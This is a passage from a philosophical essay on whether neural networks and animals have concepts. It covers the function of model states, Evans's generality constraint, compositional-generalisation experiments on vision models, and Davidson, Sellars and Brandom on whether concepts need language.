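Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude, surprisingly, that CLIP is a worse candidate for representing the world than a fine-tuned text-only model. They argue that matching pictures to captions gives a model's states no obvious function that concerns the world. This is hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello. If predicting moves can select for states that track the board, matching "a dog on a beach" to the right photograph should be able to select for states that track dogs. In a 2026 post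 for the Brains Blog, they maintain that a model needs the right learning history to represent anything beyond patterns of pixels. They are more optimistic about recent robot models, which train on images, language and movements together, because some states in these models survive training by helping actions succeed.

For an image-only network, the appeal to function does not settle whether grouping a fox with dogs is a mistake. A state that stood for dogs would help DINO match a crop of a dog's head with a crop of its hind legs, but a state that stood for both dogs and foxes would probably help just as much. DINO's training gives no reason to call one of these the state's real function rather than the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that the contents of a network's states may be partly or wholly alien to us, in which case DOG might not be among them.

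The appeal to function can also count against language models. On a strict reading, the function of a model that has only been pretrained is to continue text. It could do this by representing which sentences are common, without representing what they are about, and its tendency to repeat popular misconceptions fits that explanation well. Using the model afterwards to answer questions would not change its function, because a use that didn't help shape the model's states can't explain why they are there. A chatbot trained for a practical job would be a better candidate for representing the world. If developers trained one to advise gardeners and scored it by whether the plants recovered, it would need to keep track of mildew and not just the word "mildew". The strict reading differs from the more generous one on pretraining, but on both readings further training can give a model functions that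 concern the world.

### A test or a definition?

Allen presented his three conditions as an empirical approach, not an analysis of what concepts are. He compared meeting them to finding a victim's blood on someone's socks. The blood is a good reason to suspect that person of murder, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a murderer.

Parellada objects that we know what murder is before anyone examines the socks, whereas nobody has a settled idea of what it would be for an animal to have a concept. Allen's proposal helps to supply one. Fieldwork can establish whether vervets detect their own mistakes, but not whether a creature that does so has a concept. Parellada thinks the proposal is a good one and makes most sense if the three conditions are sufficient for having a concept.

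The objection seems right. Davidson and Allen could have agreed about everything the same monkeys did and still disagreed about whether the monkeys had concepts. But the conditions are too easy to meet to be sufficient. Suppose an email program contains two spam filters that work in different ways. Whenever the filters classify a message differently, the program retrains the less confident one on the other's output. The program as a whole distinguishes spam from other mail, catches some of its own errors and improves as a result, yet few people would credit it with the concept SPAM.

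Allen's argument handles the email program better than the list of conditions alone does. He thought error detection supports attributing a concept because only an internal representation could explain the detection. In the email program, a simple comparison between two verdicts explains it, as anyone can confirm by reading the code. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, but researchers can look for the internal standard that supposedly explains its corrections, disable it, and see whether the corrections stop.

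## The case that concepts must recombine freely

An internal state can guide behaviour, and can be wrong, while serving only one purpose and playing no role in other thoughts. An ant's response to oleic acid might involve such a state. Many philosophers think that a concept must be usable in many different thoughts. Gareth Evans gave the best-known version of this requirement in 1982 and called it the generality constraint. It says that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F.

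Suppose Anna can think that her dog Rex is hungry and that her cat Tom is asleep. If she has the concepts REX, TOM, HUNGRY and ASLEEP, the constraint implies that she can also think that Rex is asleep and that Tom is hungry. She needn't believe these thoughts, only be able to consider them. The obvious explanation is that her thoughts have parts, and that the same HUNGRY occurs in thoughts about Rex and thoughts about Tom. If her thought that Rex is hungry were one indivisible state, like the low-fuel light on a dashboard, it would give us no reason to expect that she could think the other three. Parts would also let her form a hundred thoughts from concepts of ten individuals and ten properties.

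A single sorting task can't show whether concepts recombine freely. A pigeon that learns to peck at red squares might represent red and square separately, or it might have one detector for red squares. It would peck the same way in either case, even at new pictures. Teaching it to peck at blue circles as well doesn't help, because it could use a second detector for those. A better experiment would teach the pigeon to report colour and shape, using red squares, blue squares and blue circles, and then show it a red circle. Training needs three of the four combinations because a pigeon that had seen only red squares and blue circles could not tell whether a reward was for the colour or the shape.

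Even a pigeon that passed would fall short of what Evans described, because recognising a red circle on a screen is not the same as thinking of a particular thing that it is red. The same goes for image networks, since the embedding of a photograph of Rex asleep doesn't obviously contain one part that picks out Rex and another that describes him.

### How much recombination is enough?

On the strongest reading, a thinker must be able to combine all its concepts in every possible way. In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers accepts that people can do this but thinks the ability has a special source, our capacity to suppose things. A child supposes that a banana is a telephone and pretends to dial it, and an adult supposes that the shop is shut and works out what to cook instead. Someone who can suppose anything can combine any concept with any other. But supposing is useful only to a creature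 that already has beliefs and makes plans, so Carruthers concludes that it evolved late and can't be what first made thought possible.

Carruthers therefore defends a weaker version. A creature that can think that a is F must be able to think that *something* else is F, and that a has *some* other property. Anna would meet this condition if she could also think that Tom is hungry and that Rex is wet, even if she could never combine WET with TOM. Carruthers thinks this is enough to show that a thought has parts.

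Carruthers argues that honeybees meet this standard. The angle of a returning forager's dance indicates the direction of food relative to the sun, and the number of waggles indicates the distance, so the two can vary separately. Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to fly to a feeder, released them somewhere else and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew the course they had been about to take, then circled, and then flew straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive. Carruthers takes the flights to the feeder as evidence that bees can work out a new route from any landmark they know. A natural description is that such a bee combines a representation of where it is with different representations of where to go.

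In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) replies that honeybees do not satisfy the generality constraint. Some of this disagreement may come from different interpretations of the constraint. *Varieties of the generality constraint* warns that appealing to it without specifying an interpretation causes problems. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, Carruthers (2012) argues that some versions are badly motivated and that the others support the case for invertebrate concepts.

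The weak version would be too easy to meet if it required only recombination. A clothes shop's stock database can pair any garment with any colour, including pairs the shop has never sold, and nobody would credit it with the concept SHIRT. Carruthers can exclude the database because he also requires beliefs and desires that interact to produce plans, and that do so because of the parts they contain, so the parts must affect what the creature does.

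In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Elisabeth Camp (2009) takes a position between the two readings. She argues that a thinker must be able to entertain many, though not all, of the thoughts that recombination would produce, and must be able to do so when it isn't perceiving the things they are about. A cat that could represent mice only while it saw or smelled one would not qualify. The bees do surprisingly well on this second requirement because the food is far away when they dance, though a critic could say that the dance is itself a stimulus for the bees that follow it. Shea (2022) similarly complains that most psychological research on concepts has studied categorisation, partly because it is easy to show people something and record their response. Shea points out that people also use concepts to work out what to do when nothing in front of them prompts the thought.

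These standards would ask quite different things of a network:

- **Carruthers's weak version** requires that the network represent red in much the same way whether the red thing is a square or a circle, and that this representation affect what it does.
- **The strong version** requires that it cope with any pairing, however odd, and treat the result sensibly. A language model told that a piano is pregnant should be able to say what would follow.
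- **Camp's version** requires that it use its representation of dogs when there are no dogs in the input.

An image-only network fails Camp's test however well it recombines, because it computes nothing until someone gives it a picture. Language models are harder to judge. A model trained only on text never encounters a dog, so in one sense all its processing about dogs is independent of dogs. If we instead count the word "dog" as the stimulus, a fair test would be to ask the model, without mentioning dogs, how a farmer could move some sheep, and check whether its features for dogs became active and contributed to the answer.

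### Concepts as connectors

Shea (2023) agrees that concepts recombine, but he thinks this is only half of what makes them useful. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* distinguishes two ways of processing information. An image classifier learns to map one range of pictures to "train" and another to "cherry". Each mapping is appropriate only because of what those particular pictures tend to show, so Shea calls the computation content-specific. By contrast, someone who reasons that Abe flies because all sparrows fly and Abe is a sparrow follows a pattern that would work equally well for bats. Such general patterns need parts that can move from one thought to another.

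According to Shea, human concepts take part in both kinds of processing and connect them. He develops this view in his book *Concepts at the Interface*, where he describes a concept as a label in working memory. The thinker can combine the label with others without having to handle all the information behind it, but can also use it to reach that information, much of which is in special-purpose systems such as those for vision, movement and emotion.

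Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, illustrates Shea's account with lavender. Someone can infer that some plants are purple from the premise that lavender is a purple plant, without knowing what lavender smells like. When deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door, the same person might picture it there, imagine the hum of bees and remember that it grows well in south-facing spots. On Shea's account, they can reach a decision this way without first translating the picture and the hum into premises. Fisher calls the feature that makes this possible "plug-and-playability".

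She thinks language models lack it. They can't see, smell or pick lavender, so they can't simulate doing so either. She also doubts that they have anything equivalent to long-term memory, because they generate each answer afresh from statistical patterns in text. She leaves open whether they can reason abstractly.

The argument about memory seems weaker than the one about the senses. People also construct their answers afresh when asked about lavender, and the important question is whether stored information guides the construction. A model's weights can store information without an entry labelled "lavender". The argument about the senses works best against models trained on text alone. Many current models also process images, though processing a photograph of lavender doesn't show that a model can imagine lavender by a door.

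In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea largely agrees with Fisher that language models don't think in the way he describes, but he is less sure that they have no sensory resources. A model that learns from text how similar colours are to one another might have a special-purpose representation of colour in which it could run simulations. His main reply is that "concept" is a theoretical term that we can define in several ways. A demanding definition could require everything he finds in human deliberation, including simulation, working memory and monitoring one's own thinking. A less demanding one could require only general-purpose combination, and would apply to young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. Having concepts in this second sense would explain less about what the thinker can do.

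This is a sensible way to avoid arguing about a word. With it, Fisher's argument gives a reason to think that language models lack one important human ability, but it doesn't settle whether they have concepts in the narrower sense. That depends on how well they recombine, which researchers can test.

### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick's *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) was an early attempt to test neural networks for concepts. It starts from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that concepts are the parts of thoughts, that a thought gets its content from its parts, and that concepts cause what we think and do. Lovering and Pavlick wrote four tests for this theory in the style of unit tests, which programmers use to check whether one piece of a system behaves as its specification requires.

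Their pictures showed simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two edges (clean or fuzzy). They compared five image networks. One had been trained on ImageNet's labels, and two were image encoders from CLIP. These three had no further training on the new pictures. The other two started from random weights and learned the 18 classes directly. Probes on the networks' outputs identified the classes and detected the individual properties.

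The networks did well on three of the tests:

- **Grounding.** The right visual properties should determine the class name. Accuracy was about 98%. When the researchers made colour a misleading clue, so that 99% of a class had the same colour in training, the pretrained networks still scored 75% on pictures where colour no longer helped. Guessing would give 5.6%.
- **Reuse.** A probe that learns to detect "vertical" from some classes should detect it in others, where it occurs with different shapes and edges. Probes that had trained on only one class per property were right about 75% of the time on new classes, and those with more varied training did better.
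- **Modularity.** Removing the information about layout should leave the information about shape and edges intact. It mostly did.

The fourth test was whether these properties caused the network's answers. If they did, removing the layout information should leave the system unable to tell apart two classes that differ only in layout. All five systems failed, because they still told such classes apart far better than chance. The classifier that named the classes was apparently relying on something other than what the layout probe had found.

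Lovering and Pavlick left the cause open. A network might represent "dax" as a separate unit alongside its representations of the parts, and use only that unit to name the class. The removal may also have been incomplete, since their method deleted only the most prominent direction in the activations that carried the information. Deleting more directions made the system worse at everything. They also looked for signs that earlier layers identified the parts and later ones assembled them. The parts tended to become detectable first, but errors about the parts didn't reliably predict errors about the whole.

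These tests are now mainly of historical interest because better methods of intervening on networks have since appeared. But they show clearly how a network could pass a test of recombination without its parts functioning as Fodor or Carruthers requires. They also concern an easy kind of combination. "Vertical", "oval" and "fuzzy" define the same class in any order, but swapping "dog" and "man" in "the dog bit the man" changes the meaning.

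### New combinations of familiar properties

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh later tested recombination on a larger scale in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained networks on only some of the possible combinations of two properties, such as colour and shape. When each property had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, networks that started from random weights were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen. On the others, their accuracy at recognising digits in coloured pictures dropped by around 78%. A few properties transferred much better, including the orientation of one set of shapes, where the drop was only 3%.

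Training on four times as many pictures of the same combinations did not close the gap. Each value appeared in only one combination in that experiment, and if every red thing is a square, a network can't learn from more red squares which of the two labels goes with the colour. Adding new combinations helped much more. Once training covered more than about three quarters of the possible combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the image collections.

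The networks that generalised well had a simple internal structure. Each embedding was close to the sum of one list of numbers for the colour and another for the shape:

e(red, square) ≈ u(red) + u(square)

If each embedding is exactly the sum of a vector for its color and a vector for its shape, three cells of a two-by-two grid determine the fourth. Subtracting the embedding of a blue square from that of a red square and adding that of a blue circle cancels the blue and square terms, leaving u(red) + u(circle), the embedding of a red circle. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the sums are exact and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for a simple classifier to get every other combination right, however large the grid.

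Pretrained networks have some of this structure. The researchers estimated the parts from two combinations per value, then used them to classify new combinations. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2, an image-only network, did best on properties such as shape and orientation. The best network for a given property often exceeded 90% accuracy, but no network classified everything correctly.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, then proved something close to the converse. For properties with two values, and under standard ways of training a classifier, perfect and stable generalisation is possible only if the embeddings are sums of this kind and the directions for different properties are at right angles. In real embeddings from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, such sums explained 40% to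 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Networks with more additive embeddings were also more accurate on new combinations. The proof gives a reason to expect this correlation, but the correlation does not show that the networks use the parts for anything, which is where Lovering and Pavlick's systems failed.

Other recent results are mixed. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) reports strong performance on new pairings of animals with backgrounds and textures, which improved with more pretraining. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) includes tests on pictures of a single coloured shape. After fine-tuning, CLIP scored 95% on familiar combinations and 94% on new ones in the validation pictures, while ViLT, another image-text network, fell from 96% to 64%. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in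 *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models and concluded that general-purpose designs lack the necessary built-in biases. Their own design, with some built-in independence between properties, improved accuracy by about 23% over the baselines.

Good results from pretrained networks warrant some caution, because a combination that is new to the probe may not be new to the network. If a researcher withholds pictures of elephants in snow from the probe's training set, the network may still have processed many in pretraining. Even very large collections have gaps, though. Uselis and colleagues found that most noun-adjective pairings never occurred in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures. Their example of a plausible pairing that is rare or missing is "melted apple".

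### Two objects at once

Most of these experiments involve one object at a time, but Evans's constraint involves two. Someone who can think that the cube is red and the ball is blue should also be able to think that the cube is blue and the ball is red, without confusing the two thoughts. Adding the parts for red, cube, blue and ball gives the same total for both scenes, because the order of addition makes no difference. A network with only this additive structure could not tell which of two objects was red, even though the same structure makes it easy to recognise a red circle for the first time.

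Image-text models can now solve simple versions of this problem. *Auto-Comp* (2026) tested three that generate text, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and all were right more than 88% of the time when the wrong description swapped the properties of two objects. Their performance collapsed on a harder set in which properties were repeated, although leading models in the study did well with single objects. The paper attributes the collapse to the part of the model that processes the image, which it says loses track of which properties belong to which object. These models are fairly small, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. Still, it is good evidence that a model can reliably recognise red things and cubes but have trouble representing that the cube is the red one.

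### Is human thought fully general?

People don't combine their concepts perfectly either. Most readers know every word in "the mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" but struggle to form the thought it expresses. People who glimpse several coloured letters sometimes report the colour of one with the shape of another. It is also unclear what thinking that the number seven is asleep would involve. If having concepts required satisfying the strongest reading of the constraint, people might not have concepts at all.

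Evans excluded combinations like the last one, in which the property is of the wrong type for the thing. Defenders can explain the other failures as limits on memory and attention, not on concepts. The sentence about the mouse becomes clear with pencil and paper, and the letters with a longer look. This defence is reasonable, but it requires separating what someone's concepts permit from what that person manages on a given occasion. Shea's approach is safer because he identifies concepts by pointing to the representations we use in deliberation, and allows that these might not recombine freely. If they don't, we would have been wrong about concepts, but we would not conclude that people lack them. That seems right, and it is a good reason to treat full generality as a hypothesis about human thought and to require only a weaker form of generality from networks.

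We should allow networks the same slips we allow people. If a model misreports which of six objects is red but answers correctly when it can examine enlarged pictures of them one by one, its mistake is like that of a person who glimpsed the letters. Accuracy that depends on how common a combination was in training is more worrying. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) cites evidence that performance on unseen combinations depends on the frequency and diversity of the pretraining data, and that scaling alone has not solved the problem. People also find familiar combinations easier, so some dependence does not count against a model. But if a model could describe a red apple and a blue car but not a blue apple, however long it had to examine the image, we would have reason to doubt that it was using the same concept BLUE in both cases.

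## The case that concepts need language

Several influential philosophers would deny that a creature without language has concepts, even if its representations guide its behaviour, can be wrong and combine freely with one another. They think that concepts require something only language supplies, but not that all thought is silent speech or that people can think only what they have words for. For Donald Davidson, language supplies the idea that one might be wrong. For Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, it supplies the ability to connect what one says with reasons. An objection to one of these arguments often does not affect the other.

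### The dog and the oak tree

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson discusses a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, but the dog misses this and barks up the oak. Malcolm held that anyone watching could rightly say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson adds that the oak is the oldest tree in sight. A person might believe the cat went up the oak without believing it went up the oldest tree in sight, and we could find out by asking. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of the question of whether the dog believes one without the other.

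It is also doubtful that the dog thinks of the oak as a tree. For Davidson, a belief is about trees because of its connection with other beliefs, for example that trees grow, need water and can burn. No particular one of these is required, but someone with none of them would not be thinking about trees. If we try to work out which of them the dog has, we soon reach some we have no idea how to test for. Davidson concludes that a creature has many beliefs or none, a position known as holism about belief.

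Holism explains why sorting is not enough, since a dog could learn to tell trees from lamp posts without any further beliefs about either. But it does not show that language is necessary. Davidson thought it suggested only that there probably can't be much thought without language. Some of the difficulty in describing a dog's beliefs may also come from our vocabulary. The dog might have beliefs about things that cats escape up, a group that includes trees, fences and drainpipes but has no name in English. We could look for such beliefs by checking where a dog searches when it loses a cat between a fence and a pond.

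### Surprise and the idea of error

Davidson's main argument is more ambitious. In "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), he remarks that mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes. In his view, they would have the concept CAT only if they could make sense of misapplying it, which means judging that something is a cat when it is not. "Rational Animals" connects this requirement with language in three steps:

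- Every thought, including every hope, fear and intention, depends on a background of beliefs.
- A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and so understands that a belief can be true or false.
- A creature can have the concept of belief only if it has language.

To show that believers need the concept of belief, Davidson imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding nothing. He is surprised, and he thinks this requires him to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, and so come to think that his earlier belief was false. Just swapping one belief for another would not be enough. A creature that could not notice the contrast and draw this conclusion might be startled but not surprised. Davidson claims that anyone with a general stock of beliefs must be open to such surprises.

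Davidson argues that conversation is certainly sufficient for having the concept of belief. To disagree with someone, you have to think of both of you as talking about the same world, and of at least one of you as wrong about it. To show that the concept requires language, he also needs to show that nothing else would be sufficient, and he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He offers an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground could see which direction an object was in but could not work out how far away it was. Someone free to move can sight the object from two places and calculate the distance from the angles, as surveyors do. Davidson suggests that a lone creature is similarly limited to one view of things, and that it could get the idea of how things are objectively only from a second creature, with language as the baseline between them.

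Davidson uses triangulation for a different purpose in his later essays. "The Second Person" (1992) considers a dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell. We say the dog is responding to the bell, though it would respond in the same way to the same vibrations beside its ears, whatever caused them, or to the same stimulation of its nerves. Davidson thinks the bell is the right answer because we respond to it too. We find its rings similar, we find the dog's responses similar, and the bell is where the causal chains leading to the dog and to us meet. A child learning to say "table" and the adult who rewards the child are related to the table as the dog and we are to the bell. Davidson argues that without a second creature, there would be no answer to the question of whether the first was responding to things in the world or to events at its own skin.

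This kind of triangulation does not require language. Davidson finds it in schools of fish and in monkeys that react to one another's alarm calls, but he does not credit these animals with beliefs. Triangulation makes error possible, because one monkey's call may lead another to expect a snake that isn't there. But he thinks the monkeys could grasp that there has been an error only if they could tell each other things that are true or false.

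### Does the idea of error need a second speaker?

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, accepts that conversation gives people a use for the idea of error but describes two other ways they could get one. Suppose you think you see a man on a hillside, then walk closer and find only a small withered tree. You know that men don't turn into trees, so you have to give up one of your beliefs. If you have the concept of belief, you can apply it to your earlier mistake. Your two views of the hillside, a couple of minutes apart, take the place of Davidson's two speakers. Alternatively, a creature might recognise what another one thinks without sharing a language with it, as we seem to do when we watch Malcolm's dog.

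These possibilities seem enough to block the step to language, which Davidson admitted he could not prove. His discussion of Arthur, a superdog invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss, adds to the doubt. Arthur comes from another planet, hatches alone on Earth and has no language. He heats a strange metal and tries to hammer it flat, but it won't bend. He paces, sits staring for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much hotter fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and can reflect on them. Davidson therefore has to deny that Arthur is surprised, and it is hard to see what reason he could give apart from Arthur's lack of language.

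The hillside example also casts doubt on the claim that believing requires the concept of belief. As Ludwig notes, one can give up the belief in the man without having that concept. Malcolm's dog could see the cat in the maple and stop expecting it to be in the oak, without thinking about its own earlier state of mind. Parellada similarly attributes to vervet monkeys beliefs about the world but not beliefs about beliefs. Davidson could reply that an expectation that changes with the evidence is not yet what he means by a belief. He can use the word that way, but the monkeys would still have something that can be wrong and that they can correct, which is most of what Colin Allen wanted from a concept.

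Montminy argues in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it shows at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate with others, not, as Davidson hoped, that it must already have done so. A creature that had always lived alone could still count as a thinker. Montminy also denies that triangulation settles whether thoughts are about distant objects or about patterns at the senses. One reason to doubt that it does is that two creatures' responses usually have more than one shared cause. The dog and its trainer both respond to the bell, but also to the hammer that strikes it.

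### Labels and descriptions

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars imagines John, who sells neckties. When John's shop gets electric light, his blue ties look green indoors, and he learns to say that a tie *looks* green but is really blue. Sellars argues that even the concept GREEN takes knowledge of this kind. To have it, a speaker must both say "This is green" whenever there is something green to look at in good light and know that the light is good for judging colours. That knowledge requires many other concepts. Sellars allows that a child picks up many separate habits of response along the way, but he doesn't count these as concepts.

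Sellars's case for language rests on a further claim about how people get concepts. On his account, other people train a child to make the right sounds in the right situations, and the child becomes aware of green things *as* green when they master the language. He argued that the child can't get the concept GREEN by first noticing what green things share and then learning a word for it, because noticing that something is green already takes the concept. He called this position psychological nominalism and held that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair". He added that when we say someone knows a tie is green, we are placing that person in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

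Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, turns this into a contrast between labelling and describing. Suppose you have a wand that lights up whenever you point it at something "grivey". You discover that doorknobs and cats are grivey, while microphones and dogs are not. You can now sort things perfectly, but you don't know what you have learned about them, because nothing follows from being grivey. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are equally uninformative until you learn that red means "throw away" and green means "keep".

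A parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things is in the same position as you with the wand. It does not know that a red thing is coloured, or that it can't be green all over. So on Brandom's view, the parrot reliably labels things as red but does not describe them as red. He thinks it makes no difference whether the parrot learned the response or hatched with it. Teaching it to label combinations, such as things that are red and square, wouldn't help either, because this would only refine when it squawks, and still nothing would follow from the squawk.

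Brandom draws here on Michael Dummett, who argued that the meaning of an expression depends on the consequences of using it as well as on when it is right to use it. For example, "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" are appropriate in much the same circumstances, but only the first implies that lightning won't kill the speaker in the next minute.

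The parrot is a strong objection to the view that sorting is enough. To show the appeal of Brandom's view, Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, describes a child who picks out rabbits faultlessly but refuses to call them animals. Most of us would doubt that the child had the concept RABBIT. It is less clear why a creature must be able to put the consequences of applying a concept into words. Brandom also counts practical consequences, such as throwing a box away, or fleeing from something or eating it. A monkey that dives into a bush when it hears an eagle call seems to have drawn a practical consequence of this kind.

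Brandom therefore needs another premise to make language necessary. As Nelson explains, Brandom and others in this tradition hold that the use of a concept can be right or wrong, and that a thinker must be able to give reasons for it when asked. The monkey that dived into the bush couldn't do this. But we can accept that concepts need inferential connections without accepting that thinkers must be able to justify their use of concepts to others. A detective who silently concludes that the butler is lying has drawn an inference, even if nobody ever asks for the evidence. Brandom would point out that the detective could answer if asked. That is true, but it would take a further argument to show that this ability is what makes the earlier thought an inference.

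Brandom sees little point in arguing over the word "concept". He would let others call labels a kind of concept, as long as they don't treat labels as having the inferential role of descriptions.

### Could any animal pass?

Brandom's parrot fails a test that some other animal might conceivably pass. But Dummett, as cited in Nelson's *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, seems to have held that no task could show that an animal without language has concepts. Nelson objects that having concepts would then be an ability that makes no empirical difference.

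This objection is a little hasty, because Dummett could say that concepts make an enormous difference, which we see whenever people talk. But if only linguistic performances count as evidence, experiments on animals can't test his view, and we need some independent reason to accept it. Dummett suggested one elsewhere. He allowed that animals have "proto-thoughts", like a driver's wordless judgement of a gap in the traffic, but held that these can't be separated from what the animal is doing at the time. That claim seems testable. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported in 2006 that bonobos and orangutans carried off a tool they could not yet use and brought it back hours later to get food. An ape might learn to keep useful objects without thinking about the future, but results like this are some evidence against the idea that animal thought is always tied to the animal's current activity.

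### Keeping the reasons and dropping the words

Nelson argues more generally that views combining Sellars's holism with a language requirement make it impossible for anyone to acquire concepts. If children have no concepts until they have a language, they must learn the language without any, and holism prevents them from starting with one or two. Nelson thinks the only way to avoid this problem also removes the reason for saying that concepts need language.

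Sellars and Davidson both expected some version of this worry. Sellars thought that a child's early habits become part of a conceptual ability only once enough of them are in place. Davidson accepted that there must be stages between having no thoughts and having them, but said that we lack a vocabulary for describing those stages. Their answer shows that learning without concepts is possible in principle. A child can push chess pieces around for weeks before playing a real game, but chess still needs rules. However, if children get most of the way to having concepts through wordless habits, anyone who holds that concepts need language has to say what words add at the last stage, and the inferences that Brandom emphasised may not be the answer.

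Sellars later softened his position. O'Shea (2017), in *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, points out that Sellars had stated psychological nominalism in two very different ways. In the famous version, awareness is linguistic. In the other, we don't need relations to abstract entities, such as greenness itself, to explain how the higher mental processes work, and this does not obviously exclude animals. According to Nelson, Sellars extended his account of meaning in a 1981 essay to representational systems other than language, using animal minds as examples. He thought that animals build maps of their surroundings whose features stand for features of the world, as the size of a circle on a road map can stand for a city's population.

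Nelson proposes that awareness of sorts and relations requires a conceptual framework, but not necessarily a linguistic one. He applies this to birds that match pairs of shapes by sameness and difference. Other interpreters of Sellars accept the relaxed reading but still reserve concepts for creatures with language, so the reading doesn't settle whether concepts need language. Nelson also acknowledges that the later Sellars seems to have held that logic separates people from animals, an objection he leaves for future work.

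An animal that met this standard might still lack the kind of knowledge that John has about his ties. Nelson replies that Sellars only needs to require an implicit grasp of the difference between how things are and how they look, and that chimpanzees have one. His evidence is an experiment by Krachun and colleagues (2016), who gave chimpanzees a choice between a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. The chimpanzees had already seen what the lenses did. They still chose the large grape after the experimenters moved the containers around out of view, so they were not simply tracking its location. In a final test, the large grape was behind the magnifying lens and a medium one was behind plain glass. A chimpanzee that had merely learned to avoid the magnifying lens would have failed, but every chimpanzee passed. Five out of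 seven also passed a test in which filters changed the apparent colour of items, and half passed one in which a mirror changed the apparent number of items.

This is good evidence that chimpanzees don't always take appearances at face value. It is harder to say whether they grasp a general difference between appearance and reality, because they may have learned only what these particular lenses do to grapes. The evidence also would not satisfy Davidson, because a chimpanzee can work out that the grape is bigger than it looks without thinking that anyone, itself included, has a false belief.

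Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, keeps the Sellarsian claim that a concept is useful only in combination with other concepts, but rejects the claim that combining them requires the ability to take part in rational discussion. On his "relaxed holism", an animal without that ability can still combine concepts to solve problems. He treats thinking about one's own thoughts as a later development that builds on concepts. This position seems coherent, and it preserves what is most convincing about the parrot example. A parrot that used RED to work out which fruit was ripe, which perch was hot and which button not to press would be doing much more than labelling, even if it never spoke.

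### Infants and people with aphasia

Infants categorise long before they speak. In 1993 Paul Quinn and colleagues showed pictures of cats to infants three or four months old. The infants then looked longer at a new dog than at a new cat, as if the dog did not belong with the cats. Davidson and Brandom could easily accept this, since the mice and the parrot do something similar. A 2018 study by Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues is harder for Brandom to accept. Infants of 12 and 19 months watched scenes with two different objects whose tops looked the same. A cup scooped up one object behind a screen, leaving only its top visible, and then the other object came into view. The infants looked longer if the object in the cup turned out to be the wrong one. They seemed to have reasoned that the cup held one of the two objects, that it did not hold the one in view, and so that it must hold the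 other.

But infants have some language before they can speak. Many understand some common words by six to nine months, and even younger infants may benefit from hearing speech. Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Sandra Waxman (2010) found that infants of three and four months grouped pictures of dinosaurs when they heard a phrase with each picture, but not when they heard tones. This is only weak evidence against treating categorisation as independent of language, because the same team later found that lemur calls had the same effect at that age, and the infants can't have been relying on what the sounds meant.

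People with aphasia, who have lost some or most of their language through brain damage, can often still reason well. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man who had great difficulty understanding sentences but passed tests of causal reasoning and of recognizing other people's false beliefs. In 2005, Varley and colleagues reported on three men who could not reliably work out who did what to whom in simple sentences but could tell 10 − 5 from 5 − 10 and solve both.

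Other findings suggest that language still helps. Gary Lupyan and Daniel Mirman (2013) asked people with aphasia to pick out pictures that fitted a category. They did fairly well with categories whose members have a lot in common, such as farm animals, but had more trouble when they had to focus on a single property, such as being green. Those who had more difficulty naming things tended to do worse. Juliana Baldo and colleagues (2005) found that people with more severe aphasia did worse on a test that requires working out a rule for sorting cards. Strokes that cause aphasia often damage other abilities too, so these correlations don't prove that the loss of words caused the trouble with sorting. But Lupyan and Mirman's result fits the idea that a word like "green" makes it easier to attend to one property and ignore the rest.

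Aphasia is a better test of whether people use language while they think than of whether they need it to acquire concepts. Everyone in these studies had talked for decades before the brain damage, and Davidson's argument requires only that a thinker has been in communication with others. People who grew up with little language provide better evidence about acquiring concepts. In Nicaragua, deaf children who came together in new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language, which later children enriched. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that adults from the first group had few signs for mental states and did worse than younger signers on a largely non-verbal test of understanding false beliefs. Two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better on the test.

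This supports Davidson's view that the concept of belief is closely tied to language. It gives much less support to his claim that a creature without that concept has no beliefs. The adults who failed the test had jobs, friends and a working language, and it would be very odd to conclude that they had believed nothing until they learned a sign for believing.

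## Which categories networks sort by

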